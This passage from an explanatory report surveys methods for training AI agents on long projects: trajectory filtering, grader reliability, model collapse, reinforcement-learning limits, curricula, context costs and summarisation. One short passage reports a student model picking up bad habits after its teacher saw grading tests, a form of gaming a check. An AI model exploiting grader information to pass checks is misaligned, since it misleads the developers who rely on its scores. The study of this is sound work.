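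Very few successful combinations can have reached the fine-tuning data. The teacher succeeded 40,820 times on 53,000 tasks, using three harnesses. If it attempted each task once per harness, it succeeded about a quarter of the time. At that rate, it would complete five random tasks in a row about once in a thousand attempts, or roughly ten times across all 3,000 combinations and three harnesses.

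### Graders that accept bad work

A filter's reliability depends on the accuracy of the check it uses. To save money, Liu and colleagues replaced PaperBench's original judge and human-written rubrics with an open model and machine-written rubrics. The new grading gave GPT-5 a score of 60.7 instead of 52.3. It ranked the three models they tested in the same order as the original grading, so it could still identify the better attempts, but a fixed passing score would accept weaker work.

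Mao and colleagues compared a program and a language model as graders on 5,000 tasks intended for reinforcement learning, and kept only the 1,954 on which their scores agreed closely enough. Discarding 61% of the tasks suggests that unreliable checks are common. Some of the remaining tasks may also have unreliable checks, because two graders can make the same mistake.

Grading errors matter more as tasks get harder. Suppose a grader accepts every correct attempt and 1% of failed ones. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time, about 1.5% of the accepted trajectories are wrong. If it succeeds 2% of the time, a third of them are wrong. Agents rarely succeed at long tasks, so these tasks need far better graders than short ones do.

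A student model can also learn bad habits if its teacher sees information about the grader. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues included one of the grading tests in the bug reports, the teacher succeeded more often. But the student trained on those attempts tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of 500 benchmark tasks, compared with 379 for a student trained on attempts from ordinary reports.

### Loss of diversity

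When models repeatedly train on text from earlier models, rare content tends to disappear. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this model collapse. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

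Sampling is part of the cause. If one trajectory in a thousand shows an agent abandoning a failed design, a sample of 1,000 trajectories has a 37% chance of containing no such case. A model trained only on that sample has no examples of the behavior to learn from, and neither do later models trained on its output.

The same paper reports that keeping 10% of the original data in each generation left only minor damage. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) explains why keeping older data helps. In its simplified mathematical model, each generation's output either replaces all earlier data, including the original human data, or is added to it. With replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is 15 times as high in the 15th generation as in the first. With accumulation, it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first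 generation's error. Experiments with language models showed the same difference.

Li and colleagues lengthened tasks over 15 rounds and found no collapse. The mix of subjects hardly changed, although the median similarity between a task and its nearest neighbor rose from 0.22 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, they didn't retrain the task-writing model between rounds, so this was a milder test than the experiments on model collapse. Running each task in a fresh environment also removes many errors before they can spread, but it doesn't restore types of task that have disappeared.

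Machine-made data can also become less useful as models improve. The planted-bug trajectories greatly helped a weak model in 2025. RepoFactory's developers used a newer teacher to produce trajectories on the same kind of task and fine-tuned a 2026 model on them. The model's scores fell on all five benchmarks (from 65.8% to 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified), while RepoFactory's own data raised all five. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) also reports that a model trained on the planted bugs did slightly worse than one trained on a much smaller set of real bugs. But in the original planted-bug experiments, bug reports written by a language model worked about as well as those written by people.

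Mixing in real data is a practical remedy for short tasks because there are millions of real bug reports and repairs. For projects lasting weeks, developers have plenty of finished work to mix in but very few records of how people did it. Successive models could therefore keep producing realistic programs while the records they generate of how people write such programs become less varied.

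## Whether reinforcement learning makes human records unnecessary

A model that imitates a teacher's trajectories rarely overtakes the teacher. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because the model learns from its own scored attempts. Some researchers conclude that agents don't need recordings of long projects. In their view, an agent that can practice on projects and improve from its scores would learn for itself how to plan, when to drop a design and whose approval to get before switching off a billing system.

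### Programs that learned without examples

The best-known precedent is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, started by imitating human games of Go. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and learned by playing against itself. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after about four hours. It played some 44 million training games.

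In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek tried something similar with a language model. It applied RL to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions, rewarding it mainly for correct answers. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved 71.0% of the problems in a mathematics competition, up from 15.6% before RL, and learned to recheck its own steps. But its output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek fine-tuned its main model, R1, on several thousand examples before applying RL.

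In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of RL, generalized from these results. They argue that the most useful human data will soon run out, and that a model trained to imitate people also inherits their mistakes. In their example, a model trained on the thoughts of people 300 years ago would reason about physics in Newton's terms, and only experiments could correct it. They want agents to learn from streams of experience lasting months or years, with rewards based on measurable results such as profits, exam scores or carbon dioxide levels. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further by using no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital.

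Board games suit this approach unusually well because a computer can play one in seconds and the rules determine who won. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL agents never progressed from such closed problems to open-ended ones. The billing project has no complete simulator, because one would have to include the finance team and customers in other time zones.

### How much one score tells a model

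If an agent succeeds with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail score is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The score tells the model most when success and failure are equally likely. When an agent nearly always fails, another failure is no surprise and conveys almost nothing. The agent also needs 1/p attempts on average to reach its first success. With GRPO, a whole group of attempts is wasted if all of them fail. The probability of that is (1 − p)ᴳ for a group of G attempts.

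| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Average attempts until the first success | Groups of 64 attempts that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | Almost none |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 53% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 94% |

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model can learn about three bits from each token during most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before receiving a score gets at most one bit from all of them. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, an agent might write a million tokens per attempt, so it would get roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computing as in pretraining. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman, who calls one bit a month "a slow way to make progress" for models that have to learn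 to run month-long projects.

By the same reckoning, a 100,000-token record of the billing project would contain up to 300,000 bits, while an attempt at the project with a pass-or-fail score would yield at most one. This difference is the strongest argument for project records, but it exaggerates their advantage. Many of the 300,000 bits would concern the wording of chat messages, whereas the single bit would record whether the project worked. Ord makes the same point about internet text, and stresses that these figures are only upper limits on what a model could learn.

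Long attempts also use many tokens. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the time a person needs, an attempt at a 160-hour project would take about 107 million tokens. At a 1% success rate, each success would take about 11 billion. A thousand successes would take about as many tokens as Ord assumes were in GPT-4's entire training data, roughly 10 trillion.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord looked at benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models and found that a gain that takes 100 times as much computing when people use a model takes about 10,000 times as much when it comes from RL training. The paper estimates that developers would need around a million times as much RL computing to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that there is little data on how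 RL scales and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

Events since then have favored the optimists. o3, the OpenAI model in Ord's example, had a time horizon of about an hour and a half, and by November 2026 the best agents had a time horizon of about a working week. AI companies don't publish how much of that progress came from RL, so the progress doesn't refute Ord's figures. But it shows that a low limit on bits per token has not prevented rapid progress on longer tasks.

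### Assigning credit and waiting for results

Training must also identify which of the model's actions contributed to the reward. Suppose an agent chooses the one-night billing design, writes an excellent copying program for it and then fails because customers pay at night. A basic method makes every action in that attempt less likely, including the good programming.

Averaging over many attempts can separate good actions from bad ones, but only slowly. To learn how much one action matters, a researcher could compare n attempts that include it with n that don't. The difference between the two success rates then has a standard error of

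√(2p(1 − p) / n)

With a success rate near 50%, detecting an action that changes the chance of success by ten percentage points takes about 200 attempts with the action and 200 without it, if the effect has to be twice the standard error. Detecting a one-point change takes 20,000 of each. A project with thousands of actions contains many that matter this little. Models don't have to evaluate each action from scratch, because a habit learned on one task can help on others. Still, Yang and colleagues, who built the coding model Kimi-Dev, report that reinforcement learning often becomes unstable or collapses once trajectories exceed a few dozen steps.

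Some rewards also arrive slowly, however much computing power a developer has. A company can run a thousand simulated migrations at once, but it has to wait a month to see how real customers react to a month of new invoices. RL alternates between collecting results and updating the model, so 100 updates that each require a new month of results would take more than eight years. This is a particular problem for Silver and Sutton's proposal, because many of the real-world rewards they recommend, such as health or exam results, take weeks or months to appear.

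### An experiment on length alone

Longer tasks are usually also harder in other ways. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) separated length from these other kinds of difficulty. They built sets of tasks that had the same rules and required the same kind of reasoning, but differed in how many actions a solution took. In a Sudoku puzzle, for example, more empty cells mean more moves. They also used web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way.

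Greater length alone made training unstable. The agents had fewer successes to learn from, and it became harder to tell which moves had caused a failure. It helped to let the agent combine several moves into one action, such as filling three cells at once. It also helped to divide the puzzle into subgoals with their own rewards, such as completing one three-by-three block.

Agents trained in these ways could also solve longer puzzles than they had practiced on. *The Hidden Wall* (2026), WisPaper's summary of the study, reports that an agent trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve some with 45. But practice on shorter puzzles didn't help when a puzzle required a solving technique missing from the training set. A month-long project is more likely than a Sudoku with extra empty cells to require a technique the agent hasn't practiced.

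### Getting more out of each attempt

Intermediate scores are the most direct remedy. If an attempt includes m separate checks, each with probability q of passing, the scores can convey up to m × H(q) bits. Twenty checks that each pass half the time could provide up to 20 bits instead of one. The scores also show roughly where an attempt went wrong.

Knowing what to check is difficult, since even the one-night billing design would probably have passed in week one. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this problem for agents that learn from a fixed set of past data. In its examples, shortening the task hides a delayed consequence, so the agent learns the wrong behavior even with unlimited data. A developer with records of similar projects could choose better checks, because the records would show which early signs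 had predicted success.

An agent can also start from a partial solution. An agent that completes each stage 90% of the time almost never finishes a 100-stage project from the beginning, but it succeeds 35% of the time if it starts with 90 stages complete. Once it does well from there, the developer moves the starting point back. In 2018, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen at OpenAI used this method to train a program to play the difficult video game Montezuma's Revenge. They took the starting points from one recorded human game. The program eventually outscored the person who played that game.

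This suggests that an agent could learn from project records without imitating them. It could start from saved versions of the billing software, even though they don't explain the engineer's decisions. However, every version saved after week two would already reflect the decision to run both databases side by side. To practice that decision, the agent would have to start before it, with most of the project still to do.

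A curriculum, which moves from easy tasks to harder ones, needs no human record. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked grade-school mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. A model with 3 billion parameters trained first on single problems, then on chains that grew from two problems to five. It received a reward only for the final answer.

| Problems in the chain | Solved before training | Solved after the full curriculum |
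|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.8% |

Training only on chains of five problems did not improve performance on long chains, because the model almost never succeeded and so had little to learn from. Training only on single problems helped very little with chains.

The reason is that the chains required something extra. Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it should have solved about 69% of pairs, but it solved 35%. Motwani and colleagues therefore write the probability that everything is still correct after problem j as

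sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

where p is accuracy on a single problem and σⱼ is the model's reliability at keeping track of earlier results. For the second problem, σ comes to about 0.51. This supports the premise that long tasks involve skills of their own, but it also counts against the need for human records, since the model learned the skill from machine-made chains. Carrying a number forward is much simpler than revising a plan, though.

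Liu and colleagues applied a curriculum to much longer tasks. They first fine-tuned their paper-replicating agent on trajectories split into shorter pieces, then trained it using RL with time limits that increased with each stage.

### How far skills transfer from shorter tasks

If skills learned on day-long tasks fully transferred to month-long ones, developers could avoid most of these costs. The evidence is mixed. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a small model fine-tuned on four-step tasks until it completed all of them. It then completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Even when the researchers gave it a correct history of the preceding steps, its accuracy on steps after the fourth was 69% in the eight-step tasks and 50% in the 16-step tasks. At 69% accuracy per step, the model would get all four remaining steps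 of an eight-step task right about 23% of the time, which is close to the observed 25%.

The Sudoku agents may have transferred better because each additional cell follows the same rules as the earlier ones. In the step-by-step tasks, files and results accumulated, so later steps looked different from anything in training. The two experiments also used different training methods, RL in one and imitation in the other. Month-long projects are more like the step-by-step tasks, since week three of the billing project made sense only to someone who knew about the rounding rule from week one.

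Some evidence from industry suggests that skills learned through RL transfer between fields. Surge AI, which sells training environments, applied RL to a Chinese open model on long office tasks with documents, spreadsheets and web research. None of the tasks involved coding, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software, rose by 5.8 percentage points. Surge attributes this to better habits, such as keeping track of the main goal and checking finished work. In one office task, the original model listed 44 books from part of a spreadsheet and called the list complete, while the trained model first checked that it had read the whole catalogue.

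Surge has a commercial interest in this result. It also did not compare training on long tasks with an equal amount of training on short ones, so any RL with tools might have produced part of the gain. But if the result holds, it weakens Ord's guess that RL will teach models narrow skills in depth but add little general ability. It would also reduce the cost of commissioned records, because a collection from one profession might help in others.

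### New abilities or better use of old ones

RL's success could still depend on human data if RL only makes a model better at using what it learned in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models before and after RL by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

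The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 very hard school problems and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them.

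Both results can be true. Suppose a model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 60% of attempts and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 30%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only A.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL with automatically checked answers improves abilities a model already has, whereas imitating a stronger model can add new ones. If the same is true of long projects, a model would have to encounter good project management in its training data before RL could improve that skill.

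Later work has weakened that conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that RL made some of them solvable. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program can check.) As training continued, the model lost the ability to solve other problems, so the total number solved did not reflect the gain. When the researchers trained only on the hardest problems, the model solved more problems on difficult benchmarks than the original model did.

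Studies of models' internal workings also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in RL and present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes models' final output but not how they internally represent arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since RL might create some features and leave others unchanged.

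Agents that use tools may gain more from RL, because each tool result gives them new information. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 200 search questions, one by RL and the other by imitating expert trajectories. They then gave each model 64 attempts at each test problem.

| Type of problem | Original model | After imitation | After RL |
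|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without search | 84 of 100 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The gain from 77 to 81 is small enough to be luck. The difference between the two trained models is more convincing, because the RL model solved nine dependent-search problems that the imitation model didn't, and failed only one that the imitation model solved. But the researchers constructed the "expert" trajectories from notes on which paragraphs contained the answer, rather than recording people as they worked, so the trajectories may lack the uncertainty and false starts that make real project records valuable.

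### Learning during a project

An agent can also learn from feedback without any change to its parameters, by using what it found out earlier in the same job. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, studied this in *EdgeBench* (2026), with about 38,000 hours of agent activity on 134 tasks, including scientific analysis, software, office work and games. The tasks had taken experts an average of 57 hours each, and up to 320, twice the length of the billing project. Five models made three 12-hour attempts at each task. During each attempt, they could run their own tests and submit work to a hidden grader.

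Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far followed a simple curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here, t is the time worked, S_max is the highest score the agent would approach, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the curve is. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of the five models, scored 39.0 out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve.

Scores like these could rise simply because an agent gets more chances. In a test of this possibility, Claude Opus 4.8 spent 12 hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. It scored 43.0 when it worked continuously and 36.1 when it restarted from nothing every two hours and kept its best result, so it had learned something during the job. Newer models also learn faster. On 18 tasks where models began with similar scores, GPT-5.5 gained about eight times as much in two hours as a model released seven months earlier.

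This gives the strong position some support, because the agents improved on long tasks without a record of how anyone had done them. But they received far more feedback than most projects offer. The billing engineer couldn't have asked the finance team to grade hundreds of designs, while one agent reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal submitted its work 224 times, and only 27 of those submissions brought a noticeable improvement.

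The agent will not retain these lessons for its next job, but its trajectory still contains more than a hundred failed submissions and the feedback on them. A developer could use such trajectories as project records, which would include the dead ends that success filtering usually removes.

### How much human data reinforcement learning needs

Most successful uses of RL on language models fall between the two extremes. They start by training the model on human data, then use RL to extend what it learned. The amount of human data varies enormously.

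| System | What it started from | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules of each game | Tens of millions of games against itself |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A model pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens | RL without worked solutions |
| AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics | About 100,000 human proofs | About 100 million machine-made proofs |
| Kimi-Dev | A pretrained model, plus 150 billion tokens based largely on public code changes | RL on bug repairs |
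| Cai and colleagues' models | Pretrained models, plus 60 worked solutions | Three rounds of RL |

Silver and Sutton's figures for AlphaProof show that even a favorite example of learning from experience began with human work. Kimi-Dev needed a lot of additional text, and its performance rose steadily as Yang and colleagues increased the amount from 50 to 150 billion tokens. More than half of the 150 billion tokens were repeated machine-written examples. After RL training, 5,000 public trajectories were enough to turn Kimi-Dev into an agent that repaired 48.6% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified.

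The last row comes from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They looked for mathematics problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, a teacher model supplied solutions to just 20 of these problems. The student model trained briefly on the solutions, then trained with RL on a larger set of problems. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by half a point.

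This suggests that records only have to make an agent succeed often enough for RL to improve it from there. At a success rate of 1%, nearly half of all groups of 64 attempts contain a success. On a project with 100 dependent stages, an agent that completes each stage 90% of the time would have to improve to 95.5% per stage to succeed on 1% of attempts. A few hundred records might be enough for that improvement, although nobody has tested this on projects lasting weeks. Better pretraining or practice on shorter tasks might also be enough, and then the agent wouldn't need the records to get started.

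Reinforcement learning can replace human records only where something can score the result. In mathematics, where programs can check every line, AI agents have already completed enormous proofs. In the billing project, only people could judge whether a night without billing was acceptable. Records of such judgments would therefore remain useful even to an agent that learns everything else by practice, because a developer could use them to build the scoring method.

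## Training on records longer than a model can read at once

A model might learn little from even a complete record of a month-long project, because it can use only what is in its context window when it predicts the next step. In week three of the billing project, for example, the engineer traced the one-cent errors to a rounding rule from week one. If the window no longer contains week one, the model has to predict that explanation without seeing the earlier work it depends on.

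### How long the record would be

Agents can use tens of millions of tokens on a 16-hour task. At 20 million tokens per 16 hours, a 160-hour project would take 200 million, enough to fill a one-million-token context window 200 times. This estimate is very rough. Ord's figures for shorter tasks imply about half as many tokens, and the count depends heavily on how much output an agent's tools print and how often the agent rereads the same files.

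A person's record would probably be much shorter than an agent's trajectory, which includes all of the agent's written reasoning and everything it read. If the billing engineer had talked nonstop for all 160 hours, at 150 words a minute, the transcript would contain about 2 million tokens. The messages, commands and code changes from a normal month might come to a few hundred thousand tokens, which would fit in one context window. Adding what the engineer saw on screen, such as old code and machine logs, would lengthen the record, but without it a model couldn't tell what the engineer was reacting to.

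The difficulty is connecting events that are far apart in the same record, not the total amount of text. Even 10,000 records of 200 million tokens each would contain 2 trillion tokens, about 6% of the 33 trillion that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports for pretraining the largest V4 model.

### The longest training texts

DeepSeek began training its V4 models on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then lengthened the sequences to 16,000, 64,000 and finally one million tokens, the size of the models' context window. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) cites another open model with a window of that size, MiniMax M3, from June 2026.

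Many of these long texts are still finished work. DeepSeek looked especially for scientific papers and technical reports. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a training set in which each code document is a whole repository, with its files joined in path order. Such a document shows the final program but not the order in which anyone wrote it. Long conversations were harder to find. Discussions stopped at 512,000 tokens and parliamentary records at 256,000. Sessions of agents playing games or solving tasks with long inputs, which are closer to project records, made up 13.1% of the tokens.

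That training set had 352 million tokens, about a third of them in million-token sequences. Together, those sequences were therefore shorter than one record of 200 million tokens. They were enough to train the part of a model that selects which earlier tokens to use, which was the only part being trained.

### Why long sequences are expensive

Most language models use attention, a step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. The average computation for reading one token is roughly

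C = 2N + 2 × L × n × d

where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, n the length of the sequence and d the width, meaning how many numbers represent a token inside the model. The first term covers one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The second is the cost of attention, which grows with the length of the sequence because each token has more predecessors. In a standard design N is about 12 × L × d², so the two terms are equal when n is 12 times d.

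A model with the same number of layers (61) and width (7,168) as the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, but with ordinary attention and an otherwise standard design, would have about 38 billion parameters. Its attention would take as much computation as the rest of the model on a sequence of about 86,000 tokens, which is almost exactly the average length of the *daVinci-Agency* trajectories.

| Sequence length | Attention compared with all other computation | Operations to read the sequence once |
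|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.05 times | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 86,000 | Equal | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1 million | 12 times | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 200 million | 2,300 times | 3.5 × 10²² |

Training takes about three times as much computation as reading, so one pass over the longest sequence would take about 10²³ operations. By the same rule, and ignoring attention, pretraining the larger DeepSeek-V4 model took about 10²⁵ operations. Training on about 90 month-long records, each read as a single sequence, would therefore take as much computation as pretraining that model. Splitting each record into 200 separate windows would take less than a hundredth of the computation, but the model could no longer connect one window with another.

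Memory also limits how long a training record can be, because training software has to keep intermediate results until it has calculated the update. Even if it stores only each layer's input and recomputes the rest, the example model needs about 0.9 megabytes per token, or 0.9 terabytes for a million tokens and 175 terabytes for 200 million. A single AI chip holds a few hundred gigabytes at most.

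Developers can split a sequence into stretches and store each on a different chip. The chips must then exchange information, because a token in the last stretch may depend on one in the first. DeepSeek's chips compress their stretches before sharing them, which reduces the traffic. Splitting solves the memory problem but doesn't change the total computation.

Some attention designs require less computation, and DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two of them. One merges the stored information about every four tokens into a single entry, and each new token uses only the entries that score as most relevant, up to 1,024 in the larger model. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. Both also keep the most recent 128 tokens unmerged. At a million tokens, the larger model needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor and 10% as much memory for stored entries.

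These savings reduce detail. A short remark about customers who pay at night could be merged with more than a hundred unrelated tokens, or rank below the top 1,024 entries. At 200 million tokens, the second design would still require the model to read about 1.6 million entries for each new token. A model that accepts a long text doesn't necessarily use it well. Before fine-tuning, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model scored 51.5% on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, compared with 40.2% for its predecessor.

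### Cutting records into pieces

The simplest way around the limit is to cut a record into pieces that fit. Liu and colleagues did this with the trajectories of agents replicating research papers. Each piece begins with the task and the part where the agent reads the paper, then continues with a stretch of later work that partly overlaps the previous piece. Training on these pieces raised their agent's PaperBench score by 17 points and increased its turns per task to more than six times as many. Reinforcement learning on attempts cut up in the same way added almost 7 more points.

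The gain doesn't show how much the cutting lost, because the comparison model hadn't trained on these trajectories at all. Replicating a paper also suits the method unusually well, since the most important information is in the paper and the agent reads it at the start. In the billing project, important facts turned up throughout. A piece from week three would contain the engineer's explanation of the one-cent errors but not the conversation it was based on. Training on many such pieces might teach a model to state causes confidently without evidence.

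A developer could instead build training tasks around the connections that are lost when a record is cut. *TrajLong* (2026) does this with agent trajectories, turning links between distant steps into long-context exercises, and reports that the benefits for long reading and for agent work overlap. In an exercise built from the billing record, the model might read the week-one conversation, the week-three test results and a lot of unrelated material, then identify the cause of the errors. To write that exercise, a person or a model would first have to notice that the conversation and the test results are connected.

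### Replacing earlier work with summaries

Agents that run out of space usually rely on compaction, which replaces earlier work with a summary:

1. The agent works until its context window is nearly full.
2. The harness asks it to summarize the goal, the work so far, unresolved errors and possible next steps.
3. The harness starts a new context with the original instructions, the summary and the last one or two steps in full.
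4. The agent continues. Its next summary has to cover the previous summary as well as the new work.

A model can learn to write better summaries. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, start from the idea that a good summary should leave the agent's behavior unchanged. They measure

D = Σ KL( p(next token | summary) ‖ p(next token | full history) )

over the agent's actions until the next summary. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ.

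Suppose an agent is choosing between a one-night switch and moving customers in batches. With the full history, it would choose batches 95% of the time. If it works from a summary that leaves out the finance meeting and chooses batches only half the time, D for this choice is 0.83. If the summary mentions the meeting and the agent chooses batches 90% of the time, D is 0.02. Training rewards summaries with a low D and also moves the agent's later actions toward what it would have done with the full history.

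Jiang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to search documents for answers and to repair software. The model had a window of 32,000 tokens and could write up to three summaries per task, so it could read about as much in total as a version that had a single window of 128,000 tokens and wrote no summaries.

| Training | Window | Search questions answered | Repairs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
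| None | 128,000, full history | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| None | 32,000, with summaries | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary RL | 128,000, full history | 63.8% | 55.5% |
| Ordinary RL | 32,000, with summaries | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| RL that also lowers D | 32,000, with summaries | 62.8% | 51.1% |

Summaries clearly lost some information, and ordinary RL barely improved repairs for the model that used them. Training on D almost closed the gap in search but closed only about half of it in repairs. Rewarding good summaries without training on later actions gave a search score of 56.7%, lower than with ordinary RL.

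In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) took the simpler approach of giving the summaries the same final reward as the rest of the work. They first had one model do the repairs using summaries written by different models, and its success rate ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% depending on which model wrote them. They then trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to do both jobs. It completed 59.8% of repairs with summaries but no RL, and 66.4% with RL. When they left the summaries themselves out of the training, it reached 64.5%, so most of the gain came from practice at continuing from a summary. The Chinese company Z.ai has since used the method to train its much larger GLM-5.2.

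In their experiments, an 80,000-token window with summaries beat RL with a full 160,000-token window, which reached 64.0%. This appears to contradict what Jiang and colleagues found, but three summaries allowed the agent up to 320,000 tokens of work, twice as much as the longer window. Summaries lose information, but that can be worthwhile if they let an agent keep working.

A record of 200 windows would need 199 summaries, and both studies allowed only three. If each summary had a 99% chance of keeping a particular fact, the fact would survive three summaries 97% of the time but 199 summaries only about 14% of the time. A model would probably keep obviously important facts more reliably, because it would copy them every time. But the rounding rule seemed unimportant for two weeks. It became relevant more than 100 windows after the engineer learned of it, by the 200-million-token estimate,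 so a measure that stops at the next summary would give no credit for keeping it.

Developers could prepare human records the same way, by starting each piece with a summary of everything that came before it. The summary would have to be written without knowledge of what happened later. Otherwise it would mention the rounding rule because the rule turned out to matter, and the model would learn to expect summaries that always contain the clue. Both studies used agents' own attempts, so neither shows how well summaries of human work would teach a model.

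### Notes, files and updated parameters

An agent can also save information in files and look it up later. Unlike a summary, a file can keep the exact wording, and it takes up no space in the context window until the agent opens it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that letting its agents keep files and clearing old tool results from the window improved performance on an internal search test by 39%. Clearing old results alone improved it by 29%, so the files accounted for the smaller part of the gain.

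The agent still has to save the right things and remember to look for them. Its notes could omit something important, just as the billing company's second design document didn't mention the first design. Human records also contain few examples of people looking things up. The engineer remembered the conversation about rounding, so a developer who wanted to teach an agent to consult its notes would have to add that step to the record.

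A model could also store the information in its parameters by continuing to train while it reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) tested this with models of up to 3 billion parameters. The largest predicted long texts about as well as a model with ordinary attention, and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. But it was much worse at finding a specific detail in a long text, and the rounding rule was that kind of detail. Each project would also need its own copy of at least some of the parameters, or facts about one company could affect work for another.

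### Choosing which long trajectories to use

With enough long trajectories, a developer may not need to train on all of them. Dang and colleagues tested this in their study of command-line agents. They began by training a model on the first 8,000 tokens of all 59,408 trajectories, then scored the next part of each longer trajectory:

s = average of log p(token) over tokens 8,001 to 16,000

Here p is the probability that the partly trained model gives each token. A high score means the continuation resembles what the model would already do. Further training on the highest-scoring half gave better results than training on all the long trajectories from the start, and took 39 hours in total instead of 51.

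Most of the gain came from the order of training. The researchers also tried adding all the long trajectories in the second stage, or only half of them, selected by other methods.

| Long trajectories used after the first stage | Successes at 12,000 tokens | Successes at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No separate first stage, all trajectories | 111 | 110 |
| All | 120 | 123 |
| Half with the highest scores | 121 | 122 |
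| Random half | 117 | 121 |
| Half with the lowest scores | 112 | 120 |

Repeated evaluations differed by two or three successes, so at 16,000 tokens it made no clear difference which half the model trained on. The two-stage models also trained on the beginnings of the long trajectories twice as often, which may explain part of their advantage. Selection mattered more when the model trained on three-quarters instead of half. At 16,000 tokens, the best-scoring three-quarters led to 126 successes, a random three-quarters to 122 and the worst-scoring to 114.

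Choosing predictable continuations could be a mistake with project records. The model trained on the worst-scoring three-quarters had fewer successes overall, but it solved 30 tasks at least once, compared with 26 for the model trained on the best-scoring three-quarters. It solved most of the additional tasks only once or twice in eight attempts, so the difference may be partly luck. Still, unusual continuations may contain rare behavior that predictable ones lack. In the billing record, the week when the engineer abandoned a design after 40 hours of work would probably get a low score, because nothing in week one made that decision likely. A developer who kept only the best-scoring continuations might therefore discard the part of the record that is hardest to find elsewhere.

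## What robotics and self-driving cars show about costly demonstration data

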